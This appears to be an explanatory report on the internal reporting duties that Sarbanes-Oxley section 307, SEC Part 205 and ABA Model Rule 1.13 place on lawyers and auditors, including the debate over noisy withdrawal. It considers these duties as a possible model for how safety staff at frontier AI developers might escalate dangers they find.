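# The up-the-ladder reporting duties of lawyers and auditors as a model for AI safety staff

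## Why lawyers and auditors must report upward

Up-the-ladder reporting, or reporting up, means taking a concern to successively higher authorities inside an organisation, ending with its board of directors. In the United States, two professions have a legal duty to do this. Lawyers who work on securities matters for public companies must report evidence of serious violations to a senior officer and then, if the officer does not deal with it, to the board. Outside auditors who come upon a possible illegal act must also report it within the company, and in some cases the matter must go on to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. No similar rule governs what an employee of an artificial intelligence company must do after finding a serious danger that their manager does nothing about. Whether the lawyers' and auditors' duties could be a model for such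 a rule depends first on why those duties exist.

The employees most likely to face the problem are the safety staff of frontier developers, the companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some safety staff test models for dangers, such as whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Others build safeguards or write the company's reports on its tests. Much of this work follows the developer's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Safety staff may therefore know of a problem well before anyone outside the company does.

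### Enron and the lawyers

Enron, a Houston energy company, collapsed at the end of 2001 amid revelations of deceptive accounts and off-book debts. Senator Carl Levin, whose subcommittee investigated the collapse, told the Senate that Enron's executives, directors, auditors and lawyers had all failed to prevent the abuses and that many of them had profited, according to the Congressional Record (2002) for 10 July. Accountants took most of the blame, and the reform bill then before the Senate, which became the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, focused on accountants and company managers.

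The idea of binding lawyers too was already twenty years old. In 1981 the SEC ruled on two lawyers, Carter and Johnson, who had failed to correct misstatements about earnings in a client's press releases and filings. An administrative judge had found that the lawyers aided their client's violations. The commissioners reversed that finding because existing ethical standards did not clearly forbid what the two had done, but announced a stricter reading for the future. A lawyer who learned that a client was substantially and continually failing to meet the disclosure rules would have to take prompt steps to end the failure, which might include going to the board. The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2002) recounts both the ruling and the agency's later retreat. The private bar objected strongly. The SEC's general counsel said in a speech that the agency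 lacked the time or expertise to write a code of conduct for lawyers, and by 1988 it was generally disciplining them only after some other proceeding had established a violation.

The Enron scandal reopened the matter. On 7 March 2002 forty legal scholars wrote to Harvey Pitt, the SEC's chairman, proposing that securities lawyers be required to inform the board when they knew of a violation and knew that management had not promptly corrected it. Three weeks later the SEC's general counsel replied that so large a change should come from Congress. John Edwards, a Democratic senator who had practised law for twenty years, then also wrote to Pitt, in a letter printed in the Congressional Record (2002) for 18 June. He asked whether the SEC would act and, if not, whether Pitt would help him draft a law. Three weeks later he had received no reply. On 10 July he offered an amendment with Michael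 Enzi, a Republican and an accountant, and Jon Corzine, a Democrat and former corporate executive.

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national body for lawyers, had lobbied against any such provision, arguing that the states already regulated lawyers and could deal with the problem. Koniak, Cohen and Cramton (2004), in *Legal and Ethical Duties of Lawyers After Sarbanes-Oxley*, argue that Congress was right to doubt this. In August 2001, a few months before Enron's frauds came to light, the ABA's House of Delegates had voted down a proposal to let lawyers disclose a client's fraud if the client had used their services to commit it. In the three professors' experience, states also rarely disciplined lawyers at large firms. They knew of only a few cases against big-firm securities lawyers who had not already been convicted of a crime. All three favour federal regulation, and they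 did not survey disciplinary cases, but the ABA's vote is on record.

The amendment met little resistance in the Senate. Mitch McConnell tried to attach an unrelated measure on lawyers' fees to it, but said he supported the amendment. President George W. Bush signed the Act on 30 July 2002, with the amendment as section 307.

### What section 307 requires

The text in the U.S. Code is a single long sentence addressed to the SEC. Congress gave the agency 180 days to issue minimum standards of conduct for lawyers who practise before it on behalf of issuers, the companies whose securities bring them under its rules. One of the standards had to be a reporting rule with two steps:

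1. A lawyer with evidence of a material violation of securities law, a breach of fiduciary duty (the duty of directors and officers to act loyally and carefully for the company) or a similar violation must report it to the company's chief legal officer or chief executive.
2. If that officer does not respond appropriately, the lawyer must take the evidence to the audit committee, the independent directors who oversee the outside auditor. A different committee of directors who do not work for the company will also do, as will the full board.

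The SEC's detailed version, known as Part 205, came into force in August 2003.

Section 307 requires lawyers to report on less evidence and with less certainty than the older ethics rules did. *Rules for Lawyers Practicing Before SEC* (Simon, 2002) contrasts it with those rules, which applied only when a lawyer "knows" of a violation and then left the lawyer to do whatever was reasonably necessary. Under section 307, evidence of a violation is enough, and the lawyer has a named person to take it to. Edwards told the Senate that the word "material" limited the duty to violations a reasonable investor would want to know about, so lawyers need not report trifles. His Senate draft covered material violations of any law, but the final Act covers only violations of securities law, breaches of fiduciary duty and "similar" violations.

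Edwards deliberately left "appropriately" undefined because the right response depends on the case. If a chief executive looks into the report and finds that nothing unlawful happened, the lawyer's duty ends. Simon saw a difficulty in having the lawyer judge whether the chief executive's response was good enough, since companies ordinarily leave that decision to managers. Only the SEC can enforce the duty, and the sponsors said explicitly that the amendment gave nobody a new right to sue.

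Section 307 has no further step for a lawyer whose board also fails to act. Simon called this a serious gap, though he advised the SEC to leave it alone for the time being. The SEC instead proposed a "noisy withdrawal," in which the lawyer stops acting for the company and notifies the SEC of the withdrawal. Enron shows why the gap matters. Two days before Edwards offered his amendment, Levin's subcommittee reported that Enron's directors had known about and allowed much of what was wrong there, including high-risk accounting and transactions with conflicts of interest. A lawyer who took evidence of those things to the board would have told the directors little they did not already know.

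### The gatekeeper's bargain

Managers commit this sort of fraud, but the duty to report it is placed on their advisers. The usual justification is that the advisers are gatekeepers, outside professionals whose approval a company needs and who can stop misconduct by withholding that approval. A public company needs an auditor to certify its accounts, and in practice it needs lawyers to prepare its filings. Coffee's *Understanding Enron* calls such professionals "reputational intermediaries" who pledge their good name to vouch for information.

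The premise is that an auditor has little incentive to go along with a client's fraud. An auditor has many clients. If one client's fraud succeeds, the client's managers take most of the gain and the auditor keeps a fee. If the fraud is exposed, the auditor may lose the trust of all its other clients, and possibly its licence. Refusing the client is therefore in the auditor's own interest whenever the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss from exposure is greater than the loss from refusing. For example, if the fee is worth $1 million and the firm's reputation $100 million, the auditor does better to refuse when the chance of exposure is above 1%. On this premise, a law requiring gatekeepers such as auditors to speak up would demand little sacrifice from them.

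The argument breaks down when this inequality fails. One client may be so large that F rivals R, or the managers may have hidden the fraud so well that p is tiny. The partner who handles the account may also depend on that one client for income while the whole firm carries the risk. Coffee treats Enron as a model case of "gatekeeper failure", though he also calls it an idiosyncratic example that cannot by itself prove a failure of the whole system. Heavier legal penalties do not simply repair the incentive either. Cunningham, writing in the *Minnesota Law Review*, notes that the threat of liability can discourage gatekeepers from useful services such as looking for fraud, presumably because a firm that promises to look is easier to blame when it misses something.

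Salaried professionals fit the premise worst. A lawyer on the company's own staff has one client, who is also the employer, so the lawyer's whole livelihood depends on that client. The SEC's proposal nevertheless covered in-house lawyers as well as outside firms. In-house lawyers still differ from other employees because they hold a licence to practise, which the company did not grant and cannot take away.

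### Whom the professional serves

Edwards blamed misplaced loyalty more than incentives. A company lawyer's client is the company, but the lawyer takes calls from the chief executive, has lunch with them, probably owes them the job, and in time comes to treat them as the client. Courts and ethics rules had long held otherwise. Under the entity theory, as Koniak and colleagues describe it, a lawyer for an organisation owes competence and loyalty to the organisation, and its officers do not become clients merely because the lawyer works with them.

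A company's lawyer must keep what an officer says confidential from outsiders but may repeat it to the board, because the board acts for the client. Enzi used this to answer the complaint that the amendment would breach the privilege that protects communications between lawyer and client. He said that every report stayed within the corporation. Section 307 thus required reports that a loyal company lawyer arguably owed the client anyway. The ABA's Model Rule 1.13, a template that binds lawyers only where a state adopts it, already directed a lawyer who knew of harmful lawbreaking to act in the organisation's best interest. But it then listed steps that the lawyer "may" take, and many lawyers read the list as permission to do nothing.

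Auditors owe their loyalty to investors, even though the company pays them. They certify to investors, who cannot inspect the books, that the company's financial statements fairly present its affairs. An auditor who kept a fraud from investors out of loyalty to the company would defeat the purpose of the audit. The law therefore requires more of auditors than of lawyers. Auditors must be independent of the companies they audit, and under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an illegal act that the company fails to remedy can lead to a report to the SEC. The scholars who wrote to Pitt argued that requiring lawyers to report to their own client's board was modest compared with what accountants already had to do, and Enzi repeated the point on the floor.

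An AI developer pays its safety researchers and directs their work, as it does for its in-house lawyers, but most of the people a dangerous model might harm are neither the developer's shareholders nor its customers. It is an open question whether safety researchers should owe their loyalty as lawyers do, as auditors do, or in some other way.

### Duties and rights, inside and outside

Reporting out, unlike reporting up, means telling a regulator, another outside body or the public. Either kind of reporting can be a duty or a right. Someone with a duty to report breaks a rule by staying silent, while someone with a right to report may choose whether to speak, and the law forbids the employer to punish them for speaking. Section 307 of Sarbanes-Oxley creates the lawyer's duty, and section 806 creates a right by protecting employees of public companies who report fraud.

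| | Inside the company | Outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer for an issuer | Must report, if need be as far as the board | May tell the SEC in some circumstances |
| Auditor of an issuer | Must report | Must report to the SEC in some cases |
| Other employee of a public company | May report fraud, with protection | May report fraud to the authorities, with protection |

A duty to report is easier on the person who has to speak than a right to report. An employee who uses a right has chosen to accuse someone, and colleagues know it. A lawyer under section 307 can tell an angry chief executive that the law required the report. A duty also applies to people who would rather not get involved, while protections leave them free to stay silent.

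Reporting upward also has a drawback, which critics raised within days of the Act's passage. Simon quoted a securities lawyer who expected junior managers to become afraid to ask for advice, because they would assume the lawyer would go straight to the chief executive. Simon himself guessed that a duty to report inside the company might discourage such conversations and that a duty to report outside it would stop them. He added that lawyers whom nobody confides in will not easily come across evidence to report.

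## How a lawyer's report moves up the company

Part 205 sets out a procedure for the two steps in section 307. Most arguments about the rule are over which lawyers must start the procedure and how much evidence they need first.

### Which lawyers, and which violations

Part 205 binds lawyers who are "appearing and practicing" before the SEC for an issuer. The SEC's definition includes lawyers who deal with the agency or defend a company in one of its investigations. It also includes lawyers who give securities-law advice on a document they have notice will be submitted to the agency, or who advise that a document or fact need not be submitted.

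The ABA wanted the duty to fall only on lawyers with significant responsibility for a company's securities compliance or overall responsibility for its legal compliance. Fifty academics warned that a narrower rule would encourage managers to keep lawyers' signatures off filings so that nobody had to report. The SEC kept advisers and drafters within the rule whether or not they sign. As a partial concession to the ABA, it added a requirement of notice, so a lawyer who drafts a contract with no notice that it will end up in a filing is outside the rule.

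The lawyer must also be acting as the company's lawyer. An employee with a law licence who works in sales has no duty under Part 205, but a lawyer at a private subsidiary does when working on the listed parent's behalf. A company counts as an issuer once it has filed to sell shares to the public, even before the sale goes ahead. Most foreign lawyers can stay outside the rule by working with American counsel on anything that concerns American law.

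Koniak and colleagues found two weaknesses in this coverage. The duty falls on individual lawyers and apparently not on law firms, although teams share the work on large matters and each member may see only part of the evidence. It is also unclear when the duty covers specialists. An environmental lawyer might have evidence that a company is breaking pollution law, yet supply a paragraph for its annual report that suggests otherwise. The paragraph is about pollution, so it may not count as advice "in respect of" securities law, but it could still mislead investors.

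Lawyers must report a "material violation", which, as in section 307, means a breach of securities law, a breach of fiduciary duty or a "similar" violation. The law broken may be federal or state. The SEC kept the meaning that courts had already given "material" in securities cases. Breach of fiduciary duty is a broad category that includes neglect, abuse of trust and the approval of unlawful transactions. The wrongdoer may be the company itself, anyone who works for it, or an outside agent such as the bank that sells its shares. The violation may be over, under way or about to happen. Part 205 does not cover a practice that endangers the public without breaking any law or any duty to the company, however serious the danger.

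### How much evidence a lawyer needs

A lawyer who becomes aware of "evidence of a material violation" must report it. The SEC defines such evidence as credible evidence that would make it "unreasonable" for a careful and competent lawyer "not to conclude" that a violation is reasonably likely. If careful and competent lawyers could reasonably disagree about that, there is no duty to report.

According to the SEC's release, a "reasonably likely" violation must be more than a mere possibility but need not be more likely than not. Koniak and colleagues report that SEC staff members, speaking only for themselves, put the probability at 20% to 40%.

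Whether a lawyer must report depends on the lowest estimate of the chance of a violation that a competent lawyer could reasonably defend. Suppose "reasonably likely" begins at a 20% chance. If competent lawyers reading the same documents could reasonably put the chance anywhere between 10% and 60%, nobody has to report, not even a lawyer whose own estimate is 60%, because an estimate of 10% would not be unreasonable. If their estimates could reasonably run only from 30% to 80%, everybody would have to report.

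The SEC takes into account the lawyer's experience, time pressure, familiarity with the client and access to colleagues who could advise. It does not expect lawyers to report gossip, or to have drawn an inference that became clear only in retrospect.

The test compares the lawyer with other competent practitioners. Licensing and a long line of malpractice decisions give some idea of who those practitioners are and what they would do. Anyone who copied the test for AI safety researchers would have to define the comparison group.

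### From the chief legal officer to the board

The lawyer must immediately report the evidence to the chief legal officer, often called the general counsel, or to both that officer and the chief executive. Section 307 would have allowed the lawyer to report to the chief executive alone.

A lawyer can make the report in a conversation or an email. The SEC first proposed requiring lawyers and chief legal officers to keep records of each report and the response to it, partly to protect the lawyers. In one case, a law-firm associate got out of a lawsuit over a client's disclosures because he had written down his reasons when he resigned over them. Almost everyone who commented on the proposal opposed it, saying that managers would speak less openly to a lawyer who was keeping a file. An association of in-house lawyers called such a file a "treasure trove of selectively damning evidence" for use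 against the company. The SEC dropped the requirement and trusted prudent lawyers to consider keeping records anyway.

The chief legal officer must then make whatever inquiry they reasonably believe is appropriate. If they decide there was no violation, they must tell the reporting lawyer and explain why. Otherwise they must take all reasonable steps to get the company to respond properly, and must tell the lawyer what the company has done. The proposal would have required the officer to "ensure" a proper response, but commenters pointed out that a general counsel often cannot discipline staff in other departments or change a public statement alone.

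Much then depends on whether the lawyer has received an "appropriate response". Under the SEC's definition, the response must lead the lawyer reasonably to believe one of three things:

1. There has been no material violation, and none is under way or about to happen.
2. The company has taken suitable steps to stop or prevent the violation, to deal with any harm already done and to make a repetition less likely.
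3. With the consent of the board or a suitable committee of directors, the company has had a lawyer review the evidence. It has then either substantially carried out that lawyer's recommendations after a reasonable investigation, or received advice that the lawyer can properly assert a "colorable defense", meaning an arguable one, in any proceeding.

The reporting lawyer, not the chief legal officer, judges whether one of these conditions holds. Several commenters wanted to let lawyers rely completely on that officer's word. The SEC refused, because an officer could then end any matter by replying that there was no violation, without looking into it. The lawyer must weigh the strength of the evidence, the seriousness of the apparent violation and how thoroughly the company investigated, but may rely on facts and legal conclusions from people a reasonable lawyer would trust.

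The third kind of response is the most contentious. It lets a company end the reporting lawyer's duty without correcting anything, provided that a reviewing lawyer finds an arguable defence. Koniak and colleagues say this wrongly applies to legal advice a standard from litigation, where lawyers properly make the best case they can for what a client has already done. The SEC required the directors' consent so that a chief legal officer could not simply hire a new lawyer to put up a weak defence. The requirement at least means that some directors know about the report. Under Part 205, some of the lawyers the company brings in to investigate a report or to defend the company also do not have to report the same evidence themselves, generally on condition that the chief legal officer keeps the directors informed.

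A lawyer who does not receive an appropriate response within a reasonable time must report to the board's audit committee. If the company has no audit committee, the report goes to another committee made up entirely of directors the company does not employ. If there is no such committee either, it goes to the full board. Part 205 sets this order, which Section 307 had left open. A reasonable time includes time for the company to finish correcting the problem, so a lawyer need not go to the directors merely because that work is still in progress.

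A lawyer may skip the officers and report directly to the directors if the lawyer reasonably believes that reporting to the chief legal officer and chief executive would be futile, most obviously because both took part in the wrongdoing. This bypass is optional, and no commenter objected to it.

If the directors' response is also inadequate, the lawyer must explain why it is inadequate to the officers and directors who received the reports. Part 205 requires nothing further, although the lawyer may tell the SEC in some circumstances. A lawyer who reasonably believes the company dismissed them for reporting may inform the board. The SEC added this provision so that a chief legal officer could not keep a report from the board by firing the lawyer who made it.

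### Handing the matter to a compliance committee

Companies can offer lawyers a shorter route by setting up a qualified legal compliance committee. It must include at least one member of the audit committee and two or more other directors who are not company employees, and it must have written procedures for receiving reports in confidence. An existing committee can serve if it meets these conditions, but a company cannot create one to handle a report that has already been made.

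A lawyer who reports to such a committee need not take any further step or judge whether the company's response was appropriate. The committee decides whether to investigate, can hire outside lawyers and experts, and recommends a response by majority vote. It must tell the chief legal officer and the chief executive about the report unless doing so would be futile. It cannot force the board to follow its recommendation, because commenters objected that this power would disrupt normal corporate governance. However, it may notify the SEC if the company fails to act. A chief legal officer who receives a report may also pass it to the committee instead of making an inquiry.

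The SEC encouraged companies to adopt the arrangement but did not require it. Some commenters expected trouble finding directors willing to serve. Legal scholars expected many companies to adopt it because it relieves lawyers of having to judge the response. This protects a junior or nervous lawyer, who can hand over the evidence and return to work. But the person who found the problem, and may understand it best, no longer has a duty to check whether the company fixed it. The main procedure keeps that person involved until they are reasonably satisfied.

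### Senior and junior lawyers

The SEC refused to exempt subordinate lawyers from the reporting duty, since they do much of the work for issuers and are at least as likely as their supervisors to come across a violation. But a subordinate can comply by reporting to their supervising lawyer on the matter, who then becomes responsible for taking the evidence further. A subordinate who reasonably believes that the supervisor has failed to do so may report it up the ladder but is not required to.

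The ABA objected that the proposed wording would make every partner in a law firm answerable for associates they had never worked with. In the final version, a supervisor is someone who directs the work on the particular matter. A deputy general counsel who works directly under the general counsel does not count as a subordinate, so the deputy must go on to the directors if the general counsel's response is inadequate.

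A junior lawyer is only required to report the evidence once, to their supervisor. A supervisor who does nothing breaks the rule, but the evidence might go no further unless the junior lawyer chooses to report it higher up.

### The state ethics rule

State ethics rules bind lawyers for all kinds of organisations, including the private companies that Part 205 does not cover. Part 205 overrides state rules that conflict with it but leaves stricter state rules in force. The ABA rewrote Model Rule 1.13 in August 2003, the same month Part 205 took effect. The new paragraph (b) replaced a list of steps that a lawyer "may" take with a duty to refer a violation to higher authority in the organisation.

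That duty is still much weaker than the one in Part 205, and Koniak and colleagues list seven ways it leaves lawyers room to do nothing. It begins only when the lawyer actually knows of a violation, so evidence of a possible violation is not enough. The matter must relate to the lawyer's own work for the client. The violation must be likely to cause substantial injury to the organisation, so harm that falls only on outsiders does not count. Lawyers need not refer a matter if they reasonably believe that doing so is not necessary in the organisation's best interest, and they must go to the highest authority only if the circumstances warrant it.

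Paragraph (e) is stricter than its counterpart in Part 205, which only permits a dismissed lawyer to tell the board. Under paragraph (e), a lawyer who was discharged for taking a matter up the ladder, or who withdrew for that reason, must see that the organisation's highest authority learns of the discharge or withdrawal.

| | Part 205 | Model Rule 1.13, 2003 text |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Credible evidence on which any competent lawyer would find a violation reasonably likely | Actual knowledge of a violation |
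| Scope | Material violations of securities law, fiduciary duty or similar law; lawyers doing SEC work for issuers | Violations related to the lawyer's work and likely to injure the organisation substantially; lawyers for any organisation |
| Recipients | Chief legal officer, with or without the chief executive; then the audit committee, other independent directors or the full board. A compliance committee is an alternative | Higher authority, and the highest if the circumstances warrant it |
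| Discretion | The lawyer judges whether the response is appropriate | The lawyer may also decide that a referral is not necessary in the organisation's best interest |
| After a discharge | The lawyer may tell the board | The lawyer must see that the highest authority is told |

When Koniak and colleagues wrote in 2004, nearly every state had some version of Rule 1.13, but most still used the older text. California and New York had their own codes, with provisions drawn largely from the 1983 version. It was uncertain when, or whether, the states would adopt the new text. Two lawyers licensed in different states but working in the same legal department could therefore find the same evidence and have different duties under state law. States also differed on whether a law firm could be disciplined as well as its individual lawyers, which New York and New Jersey already allowed.

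### One side letter under both rules

An invented case shows where the two rules give different answers. An in-house lawyer at a listed software company is checking the annual report before it goes to the SEC. The draft shows $80 million of revenue for the last quarter, including $12 million from a single December sale to a distributor. She finds a side letter in the sales correspondence, an agreement kept apart from the main contract and signed by the head of sales and the distributor. It lets the distributor return anything it cannot resell and owe nothing for it. If the letter is in force, the company should not have booked the $12 million, and the draft overstates the quarter's revenue by about 18%.

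She does not know whether the finance department has seen the letter, or whether the two sides later cancelled it, but Part 205 does not require her to find out before reporting it. She is advising on a filing, a misstatement of that size would be material, and a competent lawyer who saw both signatures could hardly consider a violation only a remote possibility, so she must tell the general counsel at once.

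Under Model Rule 1.13, the lawyer has no duty to refer the matter yet, because she does not know that anyone has broken the law. The commentary says that a lawyer "cannot ignore the obvious", and a careful lawyer would start asking questions. But the duty would begin only once she knew of a violation from the answers.

Suppose she does go to the general counsel, who asks the head of sales about the letter. The head of sales says that it never took effect. The general counsel repeats this to her without checking it and considers the matter closed. A reasonable lawyer would not conclude that there was no violation from an unverified denial by one of the people who signed the letter. Part 205 therefore requires her to take the letter to the audit committee unless she gets a better answer within a reasonable time.

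The Model Rule could let her stop at the general counsel. The denial may leave her in honest doubt about whether there is a violation, and the rule requires her to act only if she knows of one. Even if she is certain, she may stop there if she reasonably believes that the company's interest does not require a report to the directors. That belief would be hard to defend when an 18% overstatement is about to go to investors, but it might be easy to defend in a smaller case.

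If the finance department had instead removed the $12 million before the filing and the company had dealt with the head of sales, she could have stopped under either rule.

Other facts would change the answers:

- If the general counsel and the chief executive had approved the side letter, Part 205 would let her skip them both and go straight to the audit committee.
- If the company had a qualified legal compliance committee, she could give it the letter and have no further duty under Part 205.
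- If she worked only on sales contracts and had no part in the filing, Part 205 would probably not bind her. The Model Rule would, once she knew of the violation. The same would be true if the company were privately held and had no plans to list.
- If the company had sold new shares on the strength of the false figures, the first people to lose money would be the buyers. A lawyer looking for a reason to keep quiet could argue that the company itself had suffered no injury, so that the Model Rule did not apply. The argument is weak, since lawsuits and penalties would probably follow, but Part 205 does not leave room for it at all.
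- If the general counsel fired her for persisting, she could choose under Part 205 whether to tell the board. Under the Model Rule she would have to make sure that it found out.

### The dispute over the trigger

The side letter is an easy case because both signatures are on it. Most evidence of fraud is less clear, and the SEC's proposal of November 2002 set off a long argument over how much evidence should trigger a report. The proposal would have required lawyers to report information that would lead a lawyer "reasonably to believe" that a material violation had occurred, was occurring or was about to occur.

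According to the SEC, nearly all the practising lawyers who commented thought this trigger too low. They wanted the duty to begin only when the particular lawyer actually believed or knew there was a violation. The law firm Cleary, Gottlieb, Steen & Hamilton argued that any lower trigger would be equivocal, that lawyers would apply it unevenly and that it would "chill" their relations with clients. The lawyers feared that managers would stop confiding in them more than they feared a flood of reports, though the New York City bar association did worry about lawyers having to pass on hearsay and innuendo.

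Most of the legal scholars and a few practitioners took the other side. One commenter thought a lawyer should report whatever a responsible officer would want to know to investigate. Richard Painter, a law professor, suggested a scale based on how likely a violation was. A lawyer would report a possible violation to the chief legal officer and a likely one to the board, and would have to make a noisy withdrawal only if the violation was near-certain. The idea is that a mistaken report inside the company leads to an inquiry, while a mistaken signal to a regulator may do the company much more harm.

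Koniak, Cramton and Cohen (2002), in a letter that other academics endorsed, objected to the words "reasonably believe". In criminal law, a person who kills in self-defence must actually have believed that their life was in danger, and the belief must have been reasonable. Both requirements are meant to make people hesitate before they kill. Section 307 has the opposite purpose, since Congress wanted lawyers who had been too slow to report to do so more readily. They proposed that a lawyer report inside the company on "probable cause" to think a violation might have occurred, and kept "more likely than not" for noisy withdrawal. They accepted "reasonably believes" for the futility bypass, where lawyers might be too eager to go over the officers' heads.

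The final rule gave neither side what it had asked for. The SEC rejected actual knowledge as too high a threshold for an internal report, and said that "reasonably likely" could mean less than an even chance. But it added the double negative, reasoning that competent lawyers can reasonably reach different conclusions.

Koniak and colleagues thought that this addition undid most of the good. To discipline a lawyer for staying silent, the agency would have to prove that no competent lawyer could have concluded there was nothing to report, and lawyers are trained to find innocent explanations for awkward facts. Koniak and colleagues would have asked only what a prudent and competent lawyer would conclude from the evidence, which they thought left enough room for judgement. In the earlier example, where reasonable estimates run from 10% to 60%, their version could require a report where Part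 205 does not.

The meaning of "likely" is also disputed. The Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society, which insures law firms, told the SEC that most lawyers would read "reasonably likely" as "probably", and that the explanation in the agency's release only made the phrase less clear. If a court agreed, the threshold would rise from about 20% to more than 50%, and a lawyer accused of failing to report could say that the agency had set a trap. Koniak and her co-authors, who wanted a low threshold, were concerned enough about this risk to ask the SEC to write its explanation into the rule itself.

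A lawyer must also have become "aware" of the evidence, and Part 205 does not address lawyers who deliberately avoid learning of it. Koniak and colleagues give the example of OPM, a leasing company whose fraud was the largest in American history at the time. Its law firm kept working for it after learning that its two managers were guilty of check-kiting, a way of drawing money from banks against nonexistent funds. The firm also received a letter from OPM's finance chief, who had just resigned, saying that many of the company's deals were fraudulent. The professors wanted "aware" to cover lawyers who recklessly ignore such warnings.

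Part 205 had not yet come into force when the comments were submitted, so both sides were predicting how people would behave. The critics of the final wording have the stronger case on the narrower point, because the text sets a higher bar than the SEC's explanation suggests. But nothing in Part 205 stops a lawyer from reporting before that bar is met. Simon Lorne, a former general counsel of the SEC who opposed a broad duty to investigate, still recommended that companies encourage their lawyers to raise possible problems, and thought that a company might do well to set a fairly low standard of its own.

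## How lawyers withdraw and disclose when the company does not act

A lawyer who has taken evidence to the directors and received no adequate answer has nobody left to tell inside the company. The lawyer can still stop working for it, tell someone outside, or do both. A noisy withdrawal does both in a limited way. The lawyer announces the departure, often disowning earlier work, but doesn't say what was wrong. Most states already allowed this when the SEC proposed in 2002 to make it compulsory.

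### What the bar rules already allowed

Model Rule 1.16 governs how a lawyer stops acting for a client, and the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.16 Declining or Terminating Representation* gives one state's version. A Minnesota lawyer must withdraw if continuing would break the law or the professional rules. The lawyer may withdraw if the client persists in conduct that involves the lawyer's services and that the lawyer reasonably believes is criminal or fraudulent. The lawyer may also withdraw for any reason if doing so causes the client no material harm, though Moses (2025) notes in *ABA Formal Opinion 516 Provides Clarity Regarding Permissive Withdrawal From Attorney-Client Relationship* that California leaves out this last ground.

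A lawyer who leaves quietly may not stop a fraud, because lenders and investors can go on trusting documents the lawyer prepared. The ABA addressed this problem when it adopted the Model Rules in August 1983. A comment to Rule 1.6, the confidentiality rule, said that a lawyer who withdrew could give notice of the withdrawal and disown "any opinion, document, affirmation, or the like". *Rule 1.6 and the Noisy Withdrawal* describes the passage as a loophole that resulted from a political compromise in the ABA's House of Delegates.

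The ABA's ethics committee explained the practice in Formal Opinion 92-366 (1992). *'Noisy Withdrawal' from Client's Fraud* (Daly, 2000) retells a version of the committee's example. A small private company wants a bank loan, and its lawyer writes to the bank that the company's customer contracts are enforceable. The lawyer later learns that someone fraudulently altered some of the contracts before the lawyer saw them. The client admits this but refuses to tell the bank.

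The committee reasoned from two undisputed rules. A lawyer must not help a client commit fraud, and must withdraw if continuing would do so. A client who keeps using the lawyer's letter still benefits from the lawyer's work, so the lawyer is in effect still acting for the client. Quitting might therefore not count as withdrawal unless the lawyer also disowned the letter.

Commentators disagree about whether the opinion created a duty. The consumer group Public Citizen (2003), in a letter to the SEC, read it as sometimes requiring the lawyer to disown earlier work. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Noisy Withdrawals* reads it as only permitting this, and only where the client is using, or intends to use, the work in a future crime or fraud. The passage Public Citizen quotes says a lawyer "may have to repudiate" the work, which leaves the question open. The opinion drew a vigorous dissent,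 and Daly doubted whether a court or disciplinary body would follow it.

New York wrote a permission of this kind into its code. Daly shows why a lawyer would hesitate to use it. The lawyer in the bank example would have to establish that the bank was still relying on the letter, and merely asking could tip the bank off. The lawyer could withdraw the letter but not say why. If the lawyer was wrong about the fraud, the client would probably sue. Leaving quietly was also risky, because a bank that lost money might later accuse the lawyer of complicity. Daly knew of no reported case applying the provision and few stories of anyone using it. She acknowledged that lawyers might have used it as a "cudgel" to bring clients into line, which would leave no public trace.

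### The SEC's proposal of November 2002

The SEC had already said that some lawyers might need to go outside the company. In 1992, after a scandal at the securities firm Salomon Brothers, it published a report on what the firm's chief legal officer should have done on learning of a crime by a colleague. The possible steps included going to the board, resigning and telling the regulators. Ten years later the agency proposed a detailed duty, which would apply once a lawyer had finished reporting up. The SEC acknowledged that this went beyond what section 307 expressly told it to do, and for that reason set a higher threshold than it had for reports inside the company. A lawyer would have had to act only if four things were true:

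1. The lawyer had reported evidence to the officers or directors, and not to a qualified legal compliance committee.
2. The company had given no appropriate response, or no response within a reasonable time.
3. The lawyer reasonably believed that a material violation was under way or about to happen. The SEC meant that the lawyer must actually believe this, so credible evidence alone would not do.
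4. The violation was likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or to investors.

An outside lawyer in this position would have had to take three steps, starting at once:

1. Withdraw from all work for the company, citing "professional considerations".
2. Tell the SEC in writing, within one business day, that the lawyer had withdrawn for professional considerations.
3. Promptly disown any part of an SEC filing that the lawyer had helped to prepare and reasonably believed was or might be materially false or misleading.

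The lawyer did not have to describe the violation. The SEC chose the phrase "professional considerations" because it kept the facts confidential while making clear that the lawyer had not left over fees or legal strategy. The company's chief legal officer would have had to give the same phrase to any replacement, so that a dishonest company could not move the work to lawyers who did not know that their predecessor had quit over it.

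An in-house lawyer would not have had to resign, because the SEC thought requiring it would be unreasonably harsh. The lawyer would have had one business day to tell the SEC that they intended to disown a filing, and would then have had to disown it promptly. But the duty covered only filings the lawyer had helped to prepare, so one who found fraud in documents written by others would not have had to tell the SEC. Public Citizen also pointed out that the lawyer could keep working on the disputed matter, and asked the SEC to forbid this.

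If the violation was over, the same steps were optional. The SEC reasoned that a lawyer's silence does not help a company do what it has already done. But a false statement in an old filing still counted as a continuing violation if the company had not corrected it and investors might still rely on it, so the steps would have been compulsory for many accounting frauds.

The SEC's proposal would have let a lawyer who was fired after raising concerns with executives notify the SEC and disown tainted filings, but would not have required it. The SEC had in mind a recent case at a large corporation in Florida. A lawyer there believed that the company had inflated its profits by several million dollars, spreading a cost over several years when it should have recorded it immediately. He went to the top executives and lost his job. In August 2002 the governors of the Florida Bar voted 22 to 15 that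 he could not tell the SEC, because he had learned of the accounting as the company's lawyer. Public Citizen objected that under the proposal a company could avoid a compulsory notice by firing the lawyer first, and wanted the duty to disown filings to survive dismissal.

Under the proposal, if a company with a qualified legal compliance committee failed to carry out the committee's instructions, each committee member, the chief legal officer and the chief executive would also have been individually responsible for telling the SEC that there was a violation. The final rule does not include this personal duty.

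The agency expected very few notices, and for its paperwork estimate it assumed about ten disclosures a year from roughly 18,200 companies. It thought the prospect of a notice would push directors to act, by "virtually ensuring an immediate inquiry by the Commission" if they did not. It also asked commenters how often companies ignored their lawyers.

### The alternative of January 2003

More commenters opposed the proposal than supported it, and the great majority asked for more time. On 23 January 2003 the commissioners approved the internal reporting rule but postponed a decision on noisy withdrawal. They extended the comment period to 7 April and proposed an alternative in which the company would make the disclosure.

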